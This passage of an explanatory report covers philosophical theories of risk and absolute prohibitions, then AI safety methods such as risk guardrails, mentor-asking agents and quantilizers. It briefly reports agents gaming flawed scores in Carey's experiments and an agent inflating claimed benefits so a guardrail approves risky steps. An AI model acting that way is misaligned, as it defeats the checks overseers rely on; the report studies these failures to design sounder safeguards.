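Huemer argues that every absolute prohibition faces the same problem, because it can treat an act that might break it in only three ways. It can forbid any act that has some chance of being a violation, but almost any act might break a promise the agent has forgotten, so an absolute duty to keep promises would forbid nearly everything. It can forbid only acts that are certain to be violations, but almost nothing is certain, so the prohibition would hardly ever apply. Or it can forbid acts whose probability of being a violation exceeds some threshold between these extremes, which violates agglomeration.

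Huemer's main example is criminal punishment, because absolutists disagree about innocent threats but mostly agree that nobody may knowingly punish an innocent person. Courts could never convict anyone if they needed certainty, but with any lower standard, a large system will almost certainly punish some innocent people, even though each conviction met the standard.

The same problem arises in reverse when an absolute priority favours an act. Suppose producing an artistic masterpiece matters more than any amount of modest poverty relief, provided its probability is above a threshold. A donor with $20,000 could give $10,000 to each of two artists, whose individual chances of producing a masterpiece are just below the threshold. Considered separately, each gift is a mistake, because the money should go to the poor. But together the gifts raise the chance of at least one masterpiece above the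 threshold, so the donor ought to make both.

One possible solution is to apply the limit to the total risk of everything the agent does, as a risk budget does. Huemer thinks this fails when the number of actions is large. Suppose the limit is 5% and a court convicts only when the chance of innocence is below 0.005%, a thousandth of the limit. If every conviction were at that level, the court would reach its limit after about 1,000 convictions and would have to stop punishing anyone. Limiting each juror's total is no better, because a juror who had already voted to convict someone with a 4% chance of innocence would need 99% certainty in the next case, while a first-time juror on the same case would need only 95%.

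This seems right for justice, where a defendant's treatment shouldn't depend on earlier trials. It is less convincing when all the risks threaten the same thing, such as one company's customer records, because the owner cares about the total risk.

### Prohibitions that protect individuals

The philosophers Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch answered Smith and Jackson in 2008. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that the limit applies separately to each person whose rights are at stake. Each skier runs a 4% risk of being wrongly killed, and nobody individually bears the 7.8% risk that at least one of them will be. This view allows shooting both skiers, with one bullet or two. It also explains how a justice system can be acceptable even though it will almost certainly punish an innocent person.

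Huemer points out that the problem returns if both risks fall on the same person. He also imagines a soldier who can end a just war by any of three tactics, each of which would save many more lives than it cost. With a limit of 10% per person, the results are perverse:

| Tactic | Highest risk to any one innocent person | Expected innocent deaths | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may be a civilian | 10.1% | 0.101 | Forbidden |
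| Bomb a building whose 500 occupants are either all civilians or all soldiers | 10% | 50 | Allowed |
| Destroy one of ten cities, chosen at random, with a million civilians in each | 10% | 1,000,000 | Allowed |

Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, describes an even starker case, in which driving to a shop would release a virus that is almost certain to kill exactly one person somewhere in the world. Each person's risk is about one in seven billion, far less than the risk that drivers routinely impose on their passengers. It would still be wrong to make the trip to buy running shoes, because the driver knows that it will almost certainly kill a particular person. Assessing the risk to each person separately preserves the verdict on the skiers, but it also permits acts like this one, which is a much worse result than the original paradox.

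### Judging each choice separately

Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, defends the threshold differently, by deriving one from stochastic dominance. Without a derivation, a limit of 5% looks arbitrary, since nobody can say why it shouldn't be 4% or 6%. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads. The second ticket pays more if the coin lands heads, but both give a 50% chance of at least $1, and only the first can pay $2.

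Now suppose someone has a ticket to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint a house that afternoon. Going to the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5, leaving the promise aside. Keeping a promise ranks above any such value, and breaking one ranks below. If the chance that there was a promise is exactly 50%, the options compare as follows:

| Chance of an outcome at least as good as | Breaking a promise | 5 | 20 | Keeping a promise |
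|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Game | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Painting dominates. If the chance of a promise drops to 49%, the game has a 51% chance of being worth at least 20 and painting has only a 49% chance, so neither option dominates. The threshold is 50%, and finding it doesn't require multiplying a probability by infinity, which would let even the smallest risk of a broken promise decide the choice. The threshold can be lower if the value of the game is also uncertain. For example, it falls to 40% if the home team has a one-in-three chance of losing and a loss would make the afternoon worth −10.

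A 50% threshold is far too lax for serious wrongs, as Tarsney recognises. It would let a judge sentence a defendant who has a 49% chance of being innocent. Tarsney offers it as a minimum to which stricter principles can be added, but we would again need a basis for choosing their thresholds.

To deal with agglomeration, Tarsney proposes that prohibitions apply only to single choices. The theory doesn't assess the risk of a series of choices as a whole, so a series is permitted if each choice in it is permitted. Killing both skiers with one bullet still counts as two choices if the shooter could have killed either one alone. If the only possible shot kills both, there is a single choice with a 7.8% risk, and the theory forbids it. The shooter may therefore kill both with one bullet only if it was also possible to shoot them separately, which Tarsney admits is very counterintuitive.

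Tarsney uses a chain of cases to argue that every absolutist has to accept something equally odd. In the first case, someone is permitted to take a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. If so, 1,000 people may each do this independently, although at least one innocent death is then practically certain. One person may then also do it 1,000 times over a lifetime, or all at once by pressing 1,000 buttons or a master button that does the same. It shouldn't matter if the separate buttons disappear, if the risks are linked so that exactly ten innocent people die, or if the agent learns their names. But the agent is then knowingly killing ten innocent people to save 10,000, which absolutism forbids.

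An absolutist has to break the chain somewhere. A lifetime limit on risk would break it at the third case, but it could then forbid someone a risk that others may take, merely because that person had taken more risks in the past. Tarsney would break it where there are no longer separate buttons.

### Which absolute prohibitions survive

In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach tries to determine formally which absolutist theories can handle risk. An adequate theory must give a verdict on every act, permit some acts that might break a prohibition, and forbid some that are not certain to break one. It must judge a set of acts the same way whether they are described singly or as a group. If the only two options do equal good but one is less wrongful, the theory must permit only that one.

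Theories on which an act's permissibility depends only on its own risk fail for two reasons. Lee-Stronach proves that they need a fixed threshold on some measure of risk, so permitted acts can add up to a forbidden one. They also give no guidance when every option exceeds the threshold. If the only options carry risks of 6% and 60%, a 5% limit rules out both and gives no reason to choose the safer one. The veto rule has this form, so the billing agent with the ageing disk could end up with no permitted option.

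A theory that chooses the available act with the highest expected moral value avoids these failures. But if the value of doing good can grow without limit, enough good will outweigh any wrong, and the prohibition is no longer absolute. Lee-Stronach shows that two kinds of theory meet all the conditions.

One kind of rule ranks acts first by their expected wrongfulness and uses benefits only to break ties. It permits a risky act only when every option carries some risk and that act has the lowest expected wrongfulness. In practice this is very close to zero tolerance. If holding fire breaks no prohibition, for example, the rule forbids shooting a skier who has even a one-in-a-billion chance of being innocent.

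The other kind limits the value of doing good. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, saving lives has a value below 100, however many are saved, and killing an innocent person has a value of −1,000. Saving lives then can't justify an action that is certain to kill an innocent person, but saving enough of them can justify one with a nearly 10% chance of doing so.

The skier case shows a drawback of the ceiling. Suppose saving ten people is worth 45 and saving twenty is worth 70. Each shot has a 4% chance of a loss of 1,000, so its expected loss is 40. The first shot is worth taking, since 45 exceeds 40, but the second adds only 25. Under the theory, one should therefore shoot one skier and let the other kill ten people. This respects agglomeration, because each shot is permitted only if the other is not taken. But the second ten people count for less than the first ten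 merely because someone has already saved the first ten.

Lee-Stronach defends such ceilings by arguing that the value of doing good can depend on not doing wrong, an idea with roots in Kant. That might explain why the benefits of torturing a child count for little, but it doesn't seem to explain why the second group of ten should count for less when the first shot was permissible.

### Risk as a different kind of act

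Tenenbaum thinks the whole debate starts from a mistaken model, which multiplies the weight of a prohibition by the probability of breaking it. Multiplying makes sense for someone trying to maximize some value, but a prohibition on killing rules out a kind of act, and risk changes which kind of act a person is performing. Killing someone, endangering someone and exposing someone to a trivial risk are different acts with different rules. The rules might, for instance, allow a person to endanger a life only for a very significant good, but to impose trivial risks for small ones.

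Probability alone does not set the boundaries between these kinds. A bad driver who is a far worse shot might be more likely to kill a passenger while driving them home than to hit someone by firing a few bullets from ten metres away. Yet firing the bullets counts as endangering the person, while giving the lift does not. Tenenbaum also describes a rescuer who can go to either of two groups of three drowning people, with a 98% chance of reaching the group on the right in time and a 97% chance for the group on the left. It seems permissible to toss a coin to give both groups a fair chance, but maximising the expected number of lives saved would require going to the group on the right.

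Tenenbaum accepts that each act in a series of risky acts can be permissible while the series is not. In one example, an office worker brings a dog to work, knowing that one unidentified colleague is severely allergic. The colleague would be harmed only if stuck in a broken lift with the dog, so the risk on any one day is negligible. Then the worker becomes the lift operator and spends all day in the lift with the dog. Each ride is as safe as before, but bringing the dog every day is now wrong. Similarly, it can be sensible to cycle to one concert but refuse to cycle the same route every day for ten years.

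Splitting an act into parts doesn't always change what kind of act it is, though. Firing a six-chamber revolver loaded with four bullets at someone carries a 66.7% chance of a shot. Firing six such revolvers at them, each loaded with one bullet, carries a 66.5% chance of at least one shot and is just as wrong. But running a justice system is a different undertaking from conducting one trial, and different rules may apply to it.

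This reply is probably the closest to how people think about repeated risks, and it accepts that approving each step isn't enough. But it doesn't settle how many rides with the dog are too many. Tenenbaum regards that vagueness as part of the morality of risk, but it gives someone who has to write down a limit in advance little guidance on where to set it.

### Refusing large risks and ignoring small ones

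A veto rule rules out risks above the threshold. Some philosophers also propose treating every possibility below a threshold as if its probability were zero. Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that this causes problems that a veto alone does not.

Suppose a clinician ignores risks below one in 500,000. A vaccine has a one-in-100-million chance of killing the patient. Adding a chemical turns it a pretty pink and raises the chance to one in a million. Both risks are below the threshold, so the clinician has no reason to prefer the safer vaccine. Across a million patients, the pink vaccine has a 63% chance of killing at least one person, compared with 1% for the original.

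Under a probability threshold, the size of the harm also doesn't matter. If the chance of hitting a pedestrian on the way to work is small enough to ignore, it is still small enough to ignore when the car is rigged to set off the world's nuclear weapons on impact. Whether a risk falls below the threshold can also depend on how someone divides up the possible outcomes. With a threshold of 0.3%, a commander can't ignore a 0.4% chance that a test missile will hit a building with 100 people inside. But if the missile could instead hit either of two buildings, one with 99 people and one with 101, each outcome has a probability of 0.2% and the commander ignores both.

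Barrington instead proposes ruling out acts whose risk is too great and then choosing the remaining act with the highest expected value. Small risks still count in the second step, so the clinician picks the safer vaccine.

A guardrail performs only the first step. If the agent gives no weight to harm when choosing among the permitted actions, the agent and guardrail together ignore every risk below the threshold.

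### A price on risk

Huemer's solution is to give up absolute prohibitions. If a certain violation has weight W, a violation with probability p has weight p × W, and a large enough benefit can outweigh it. Suppose killing an innocent skier counts as much as letting 100 people die. A 4% risk of doing so then counts as four deaths, against ten lives saved, so the shot is justified. Two shots count as eight deaths against twenty lives. The number of bullets makes no difference, and agglomeration holds because, if each benefit outweighs its risk, the total benefit outweighs the total risk. The drawback is that this view permits killing one innocent person for certain to save more than 100. Huemer thinks it still leaves room for very strong rights.

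The same idea gives a practical rule for actions that might cause a disaster. Suppose an agent could take 100 small actions, each with a risk of 0.0009 and a benefit of 1, and one larger action with a risk of 0.02 and a benefit of 500. A threshold of 0.001 allows all the small actions and blocks the large one. An alternative rule subtracts 5,000 units of benefit per unit of probability and allows an action only if the result is positive. This rule blocks the small actions, since 4.5 is subtracted from each benefit of 1, and allows the large one, which has a net benefit of 400.

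| Rule | What it allows | Total benefit | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.001 | The 100 small actions | 100 | 8.6% |
| Price of 5,000 | The one large action | 500 | 2.0% |

The price does better on both counts, and this isn't an accident of the numbers. Let λ be the price, and let A be the set of actions whose benefit exceeds λ times their risk. Write B(A) for the total benefit of the set and H(A) for its summed risk. Every action in A adds to B − λH and every action outside it would add nothing or subtract, so for any other set S:

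B(S) − λH(S) ≤ B(A) − λH(A)

If S has no more summed risk than A, then B(S) ≤ B(A), so no other selection gets more benefit for the same or less total risk. The proof assumes that one action's risk and benefit don't depend on which other actions the agent takes. This is often false of real plans, such as deleting backups one after another.

Weighing each risk against its benefit doesn't limit the total risk, however. If a disaster counts as a loss of 5,000 units, an action with a 0.001 risk of disaster and a benefit of 6 units is worth taking under this rule. So are 10,000 such actions, although disaster is then almost certain. Even if a disaster ended the run, the agent would on average complete about 1,000 actions and earn about 6,000 units before losing 5,000. Anyone who finds this unacceptable either thinks a disaster is worse than a loss of 5,000 units or wants a limit on the total risk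 as well.

### Who sets the price

The rule is hard to apply because someone has to estimate how bad the disaster would be. If a unit of benefit is $100 of useful work, a price of 5,000 units values the loss of a company's records at $500,000. If the loss would cost $50 million, the price should be 500,000 units, and the rule would reject the large action too, since its expected loss would be 10,000 units. People may reasonably refuse to put a figure on deaths.

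Using a threshold still implies a value for the disaster. Accepting a risk of 0.0009 for a benefit of 1 makes sense only if the disaster would cause a loss of no more than about 1,100 units. Refusing a risk of 0.02 for a benefit of 500 makes sense only if the loss would be at least 25,000. No single value justifies both decisions. The advantage of a threshold is that nobody has to estimate benefits to apply it.

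A price on risk also doesn't show who gains and who loses. A company may find it worthwhile to risk its own records, but its customers would also suffer from the loss and might get nothing in return. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's proposal that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only within a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. An operator could try to meet this condition by charging more for risks to outsiders, but a higher price alone would not give them any share of the benefit.

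### Benefits large enough to buy anything

If a disaster counts as a loss of 5,000 units, any claimed benefit above 5,000 outweighs even a certain disaster. Philosophers call the extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. In Barrington's telling, a stranger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him with magical powers. Pascal doubts it, so the stranger keeps raising the offer, up to 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life, until even a minute chance of payment seems to justify handing over the wallet. A more ordinary version arises whenever the party that proposes an action also estimates its benefit. An agent under pressure to finish has an incentive to describe its next step as vital.

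One remedy is to cap the benefit counted for any action. With a cap of 500 and a penalty of 5,000 for disaster, no action with a risk above 10% can pass, however large its promised benefit. The cap therefore brings back a veto threshold, equal to the cap divided by the penalty, while smaller risks must still be justified by their benefits. The cap works badly in emergencies, because an action that would save a thousand times more than the cap gets no extra credit for it. The cap also limits the risk that each false claim can justify, but not the total risk. An agent that claimed the maximum benefit every time could run a risk of just under 10% at each action, and after seven actions the chance of disaster would be more than half.

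## Relying on a trusted policy

Every rule so far needs a probability of harm, but for rare disasters nobody may know that probability well enough to compare it with one in a thousand, let alone one in a million. A company may have better evidence from past work. If its database engineers have done 1,000 comparable jobs without losing any records, it can be 95% confident that the risk per job is below about 0.3%. Because that figure covers whole jobs, it already includes the compounding, and nobody has to estimate the risk of a single command.

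Some researchers would therefore base long-run safety on a trusted policy, a way of acting that people already accept as safe enough. An agent could ask the engineer what to do whenever it is unsure, or it could work alone but stay close to what the engineer would do. Plaut gives one argument for asking in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*: agents in general settings will inevitably meet unfamiliar situations, and no reward function written in advance can remove the resulting uncertainty.

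### Learning from a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, work out when asking can keep an agent safe over a long run. In each round the agent observes its situation and either acts on its own or asks a mentor and copies the action the mentor shows it. The payoff of a round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet, or 1 − h_t in this report's notation. The agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs, which by the chain rule is its chance of getting through the whole run without catastrophe.

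Most learning theory adds payoffs across rounds, so good rounds can make up for bad ones. If payoffs are multiplied, a single payoff of zero makes the whole product zero.

The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor. Plaut and colleagues measure its performance by regret, the logarithm of the mentor's product minus the logarithm of the agent's. When hazards are small, this is roughly the agent's total hazard minus the mentor's. As T grows, they want regret to approach zero and the agent to become self-sufficient, meaning that the share of rounds in which it asks the mentor also approaches zero.

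The usual standard in learning theory is weaker, since it requires only that the average regret per round approach zero. Suppose the agent's hazard exceeds the mentor's by 1/√T in every round of a T-round run. Over 10,000 rounds, the excess is 0.01 per round and sums to 100. Over a million rounds, it is 0.001 per round and sums to 1,000. The probability of catastrophe therefore approaches 1 even though the average excess approaches 0. The run stays safe only if the average excess shrinks faster than 1/T.

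Hazards add up as a run goes on, but their total is smaller when the planned run is longer. An agent that expects a million rounds is more careful from the start than one that expects 10,000.

The agent also needs a way to apply an answer to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalisation, which means that an action the mentor would choose in one situation is almost as safe in a similar situation as the mentor's own choice there. The extra hazard is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. For example, if a doctor can safely ignore a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, an otherwise identical 3.1 mm spot is probably safe to ignore as well.

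### When the agent can't stop asking

Even under this assumption, an agent that asks the mentor in a vanishing share of rounds can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, although the mentor never would. The proof draws situations at random from a line running from 0 to 1 and divides the line into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe throughout. The other is safe at the section's edges and most dangerous in the middle, where its hazard is L/2 divided by the number of sections. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the agent can't infer the right action in one section from the right action in another, so it can only guess in a section where it has never asked.

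With L = 1, a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections never get a question. The agent guesses wrong in about 450,000 rounds, at an average hazard of 0.000025. These hazards sum to about 11, which makes catastrophe more than 99.99% likely. But none exceeds 0.00005, so a guardrail with the billing agent's threshold of 0.001 would approve every action.

The construction needs more sections than questions but far fewer sections than rounds. With as many sections as rounds, each error would be so mild that an agent that guessed wrong every time would still have at least a 61% chance of survival.

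### When the mentor is predictable

The mentor in that proof follows no pattern that the agent could learn. Plaut and colleagues show that the agent can do far better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary learning algorithm could learn where no error is catastrophic. Either of two conditions is enough:

- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension. This is the number of mistakes that an adversary who picks the situations can force on the best possible learner, if the learner hears the right answer after every guess.
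- The class has a finite VC dimension, and no adversary can concentrate the situations in a tiny region. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations to which policies in the class can assign every possible combination of actions.

An agent might, for example, have to learn the rule of an engineer who deletes log files older than some cutoff. The class of all cutoffs has VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension, because an adversary could keep presenting files whose ages the agent cannot yet place on either side of the cutoff. If file ages are reasonably spread out, the agent can still learn the rule.

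The agent runs a standard learning algorithm that predicts the mentor's choice, and it checks some predictions, picked at random, by asking the mentor. Before acting on a prediction, it looks for the most similar past situation in which the mentor chose that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, it asks the mentor.

The learning algorithm limits how often the agent departs from the mentor, and the similarity check limits the extra hazard each time it does. Multiplying the two limits gives a limit on the total. The number of questions stays manageable because, roughly speaking, a bounded space has room for only so many situations that are all far apart. In a follow-up on irreversible environments, Plaut and colleagues set the similarity limit and the rate of random checks so that the total extra hazard and the share of questions both shrink as runs get longer. If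 a single number describes each situation, their settings give roughly these figures, ignoring constants and logarithms:

| | 10,000 rounds | 100 million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the mentor | 1,000 (10% of rounds) | 1,000,000 (1% of rounds) |
| Departures from the mentor | 10 | 100 |
| Highest extra hazard of each | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Total extra hazard | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Longer runs contain more departures, but the harm from each one shrinks faster than their number grows. The agent achieves this without estimating any probability of harm and without the posterior over theories that a Bayesian harm bound requires. However, the result depends heavily on local generalisation. If only the mentor's exact action is safe, one mistake is fatal, and Plaut and colleagues prove that no algorithm can then succeed in general, even with random situations and a finite VC dimension.

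### Getting useful work done as well

In that model, the agent's only goal is to avoid catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues' follow-up, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026, adds rewards and inescapable states. They illustrate the difficulty with an agent that has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without help, the agent cannot tell which is which.

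Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place and follows their own path. Some earlier theories judge an agent only on how well it does from wherever it has ended up, so an agent stuck with low reward forever counts as doing perfectly well because no better action remains. The agent's shortfall against the mentor has two parts, one from reaching worse states than the mentor and one from choosing worse actions in the states it does reach. If each round's reward is at most 1, the whole shortfall is at most T + 1 times the total extra hazard. In the example above, that bound is about 10% of the maximum reward over 10,000 rounds and 1% over 100 million. The agent's average reward therefore approaches the mentor's as the number of rounds grows, while the share of rounds in which it asks questions still shrinks toward zero.

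The agent may never do better than the mentor, though. Plaut and colleagues contrast this with a 2019 result by Vanessa Kosoy, in which the agent approaches the best possible reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. That result requires finitely many states and hypotheses, which seems a serious limitation for agents that never see quite the same situation twice.

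A mentor may also be unavailable, and later work by Plaut and others studies agents that can abstain or quit instead. *Learning When Not to Learn*, written with Sarah Liaw, examines abstention in bandits with unbounded rewards. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* reports that language-model agents are safer when they can selectively quit.

### Staying close to the trusted policy

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, an agent that uses a trusted policy without asking anyone. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea. The agent ranks the actions the trusted policy might take by expected usefulness, then picks at random from the best fraction q. Suppose the trusted policy is an engineer who is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 ways to free disk space. With q = 0.1, the agent picks one of the 100 most useful, so each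 of those has a 1% chance of being chosen instead of 0.1%.

An agent that always took the most useful-looking action would be drawn to whatever its measure of usefulness got most wrong. It might free the most space by deleting every backup. A quantilizer could do that too, but only with a limited probability. If D(a) is the probability that the trusted policy takes action a, the quantilizer takes it with probability at most D(a)/q. Adding this up over all the ways to cause a particular harm gives:

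probability of harm under the quantilizer ≤ (probability under the trusted policy) / q

The bound holds for every kind of harm, including kinds that nobody has thought of. For a trusted policy with a one-in-a-million risk and q = 0.1, the bound is one in 100,000. If an agent took an action a with probability above D(a)/q, a harm that only a causes would break the bound. A quantilizer gives the most useful actions as much probability as the bound allows, so it is the most useful agent that can give this guarantee.

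### How the factor compounds

All this concerns a single choice. If the agent quantilizes afresh at every step, each choice can be up to 1/q times as likely as under the trusted policy, and the factors multiply:

probability of a sequence of T actions ≤ (probability under the trusted policy) × (1/q)^T

With q = 0.1 and a base risk of one in a million, the limit is 0.001 after three steps. After six steps it is 1, which no longer constrains the risk.

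In a simple worst case, an engineer makes six decisions in a row, each with a 10% chance of choosing the fastest option, which removes one of six safeguards. The records are lost only if all six are removed, so the engineer loses them one time in a million. The fastest option makes up exactly the best tenth of the choices each time, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes it every time and always loses the records.

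Raising q doesn't help much on long runs. To keep the overall factor at 10 over 10,000 steps, q would have to be about 0.9998. The agent could then discard only about the worst 0.02% of the engineer's options at each step, so it would hardly differ from an imitation of the engineer.

The agent can avoid this problem by choosing once among whole policies. It ranks complete ways of doing the job, each of which specifies how to respond to whatever happens, and picks one from the best tenth. The limit is then 0.00001, however many steps the job has. Alternatively, if the agent drafts ten complete policies as the engineer might and carries out the best, no outcome becomes more than ten times as likely. But it has to stick with its choice, because the factors multiply again if it drafts ten new policies after every result, as an agent that constantly replans might.

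### When costs add up instead

Repeated quantilization is safe if each harm comes from a single action. If the engineer's chance of causing harm is at most one in 100 million at every step, in any situation the agent might create, then the engineer's total risk over 10,000 steps is at most 0.01%. With q = 0.1, the agent's total risk is at most 0.1%. Quantilization raises the limit on each step's risk by a factor of 1/q, and because these limits add across steps, the limit on total risk rises by the same factor.

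That assumption can fail badly. In an example of Taylor's, a trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and the trusted policy decides by tossing a coin. Unknown to the designers, another computer records each sale as a 1 and each purchase as a 0, and after a million minutes runs the record as software. The program could encode dangerous software in its trades without making any single trade more than twice as likely as the coin would.

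Kosoy found a middle way for an agent that moves among a finite number of states. Some unknown penalty attaches to each state, and the penalties add up over time. All the agent knows is that the trusted policy incurs only a modest penalty on average. In the worst case, the whole penalty falls on the state that the agent visits most often relative to the trusted policy. The agent therefore chooses its policy for the entire run to maximise

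expected reward − λ × (highest ratio of the agent's share of time in a state to the trusted policy's share)

where λ is the price it puts on the unknown penalty. If the engineer spends 0.01% of the time working on a live database with no backup and the agent spends 0.05%, the ratio for that state is five. It doesn't multiply with the number of steps, because it compares time spent in states rather than the probabilities of whole sequences. A state that the engineer never enters has an infinite ratio, so the agent avoids it entirely.

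*Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) shows that an algorithm can find the best such policy exactly in polynomial time. The method assumes that the agent knows how its actions change the state and that the penalty depends only on the current state, so the state description has to include any dangerous combination. Tracking which of 20 backups still exist takes about a million states. The trading program would need a separate state for every possible record of its trades.

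### Quantilizers in practice

Few experiments test any of this. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that the guarantee is useful only if the measure of usefulness can't understate an action's true value by more than a fixed amount. Hidden harms meet this condition because they only make an action's true value lower than measured. If the measure can overstate and understate value without limit, only imitating the trusted policy has any guarantee.

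Carey then tried three games with deliberately flawed scores. Agents trained to maximise the score exploited the flaw in every game. One was supposed to learn to hop but was scored for leaning forward, so it leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers, which imitated only the highest-scoring recordings of human play, did better than the maximisers on the true objective in all three games.

In the hopping game, imitating the best 1% of recordings did much better than imitating all of them. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only game where the guarantee applies. There were only 380 pinball recordings, so the best 1% is about four, and even all 380 are too few to show whether the players do something disastrous one time in a thousand.

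*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes q as a risky knob, because lowering it appears to improve performance, even as the risk rises, until the agent fails, possibly suddenly. An operator who sees good results at q = 0.1 will be tempted to try 0.01.

### The mentor's own risk

All these guarantees are relative to the mentor. An agent that imitates the mentor perfectly has zero regret, but if each of the mentor's actions has a one in 10,000 chance of causing disaster, both have a 63% chance of disaster over 10,000 actions. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if there is no such mentor, it may be better to avoid the application. For a quantilizer, the limit on risk is the mentor's risk divided by q, so at q = 0.1 the engineers' 0.3% risk per job becomes a limit of 3%.

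A safe record at human speed may also be weak evidence of safety at an agent's speed. An engineer whose commands each had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster could work for a whole career without one. Cursor's agents made 10 million tool calls in a week, which at the same risk per call would cause ten disasters on average.

People also take big risks for good reasons, and MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value. For example, an engineer's emergency repairs might occasionally do great damage but be worth it because they usually prevent more. An agent that chooses among those repairs by a flawed measure could do as much damage, or 1/q times as much, and lose much of the benefit.

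### Too many questions

In the table above, the agent asks 1,000 questions in 10,000 rounds, which would take the mentor most of a working week at two minutes each. That count assumes that one number describes each situation. With n numbers, the share of rounds with a question is roughly T^(−1/(2n + 2)). Over 10,000 rounds, that share is about 66% with ten numbers and 96% with 100. A realistic description of a billing system would need far more. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the number of questions is "only barely sublinear" when n is large.

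They suggest starting the agent with a set of existing data so that it has far fewer questions for the mentor. This seems feasible for the billing agent, since the company probably has logs of what its engineers did on earlier jobs. The theory also assumes that the mentor's thousandth answer is as good as the first, but people who approve long streams of requests may well stop reading them carefully.

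### Tasks the mentor has never done

An agent asks for help mostly in unfamiliar situations, and those may be unfamiliar to the mentor too. An engineer who has only worked on one kind of database could give a confident but wrong answer about another. A quantilizer has a different limitation, since it can never take an action to which the trusted policy gives zero probability. It can recombine what engineers do but can't invent a method that none of them would use. That is fine for routine work but a serious handicap if the agent is meant to do things people can't.

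*Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions would come from. It also doubts that a quantilizer would remain one, because a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its method when it improves itself or builds new agents. MIRI is more optimistic, at least about the risk of a quantilizer handing decisions to a maximiser. A quantilizer is unlikely to do that if the trusted policy almost never would. For a coding agent, this depends on how often engineers hand work to other programs, which they now do all the time.

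Asking for help also works only if the agent notices that a situation is new. The billing system's live database and its test copy may hold the same tables, accept the same commands, and differ by one word in a configuration file. An agent that measures similarity naively would treat them as almost the same and repeat on the live database what the engineer did on the copy. Plaut and colleagues would reply that a good measure puts the two far apart, and that the agent needs to know only the distance from its current situation to the nearest relevant one it has asked about. But their proof requires that distance to be exactly right every time. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

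## What happens when the harm estimates are wrong

Every view except reliance on a trusted policy needs harm estimates that are accurate at very small probabilities, down to about one in a million for the billing job.

### The true risk of what gets through

Cumulative risk depends on the sum of the true hazards of the actions the guardrail allows, or T times their average. The estimates affect this sum only by determining which actions go ahead.

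Perfectly calibrated estimates would keep the average true hazard of the allowed actions at or below c, even if single estimates were wrong. Perfect calibration means that exactly 0.05% of the actions rated at 0.05% cause harm, and that the same holds at every other level. For example, half of the actions rated at 0.05% might carry no risk and the other half a risk of 0.1%.

A guardrail's harm estimates have to be calibrated below the threshold, and they can look well calibrated overall even when they aren't. Suppose a guardrail with a threshold of 0.001 estimates a harm probability of 0.0001 for each of 900 actions and 0.02 for each of another 100, while the true probabilities are 0.001 and 0.011. The estimates add up to 2.09 expected harms, close to the true total of 2.0, but the guardrail underestimates the risk of every action it allows by a factor of ten. The chance of at least one harm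 from the 900 allowed actions is 59%, while the estimates imply 9%.

Expected calibration error, the usual measure of calibration, can miss such errors. It sorts predictions into bands and averages the gap between the mean prediction and the actual frequency in each band, weighting each band by the number of predictions in it. If a guardrail rates 10,000 actions at one in a million when their true hazard is one in ten thousand, its calibration error is only 0.01 percentage points, but the risk over the run is 63% instead of the 1% implied by its ratings.

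Average accuracy scores have a similar weakness. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 questions about events that have a 50% chance and 50 about events that have a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but has no skill on the others scores 0.125. A forecaster who has no skill on the rare events but does somewhat better than the first on the others scores about 0.1, and so appears better overall.

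### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Suppose the guardrail's estimates are typically off by a factor of three, meaning that the natural logarithm of the ratio of estimated to true hazard is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation ln 3. About two-thirds of the estimates then fall between a third of the true hazard and three times it.

If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel when a risk budget adds up 10,000 estimates for equally risky actions. The total is still about 1.8 times too high, because an estimate that is three times too high adds more than one that is three times too low subtracts. But the total varies by only about 1.5% from run to run, so the operator could correct for the excess. Errors cancel this well only when many actions carry similar risk. If 80 irreversible actions carry nearly all the risk, the total varies by about 17%, and if one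 command carries it all, no other errors offset the error in its estimate.

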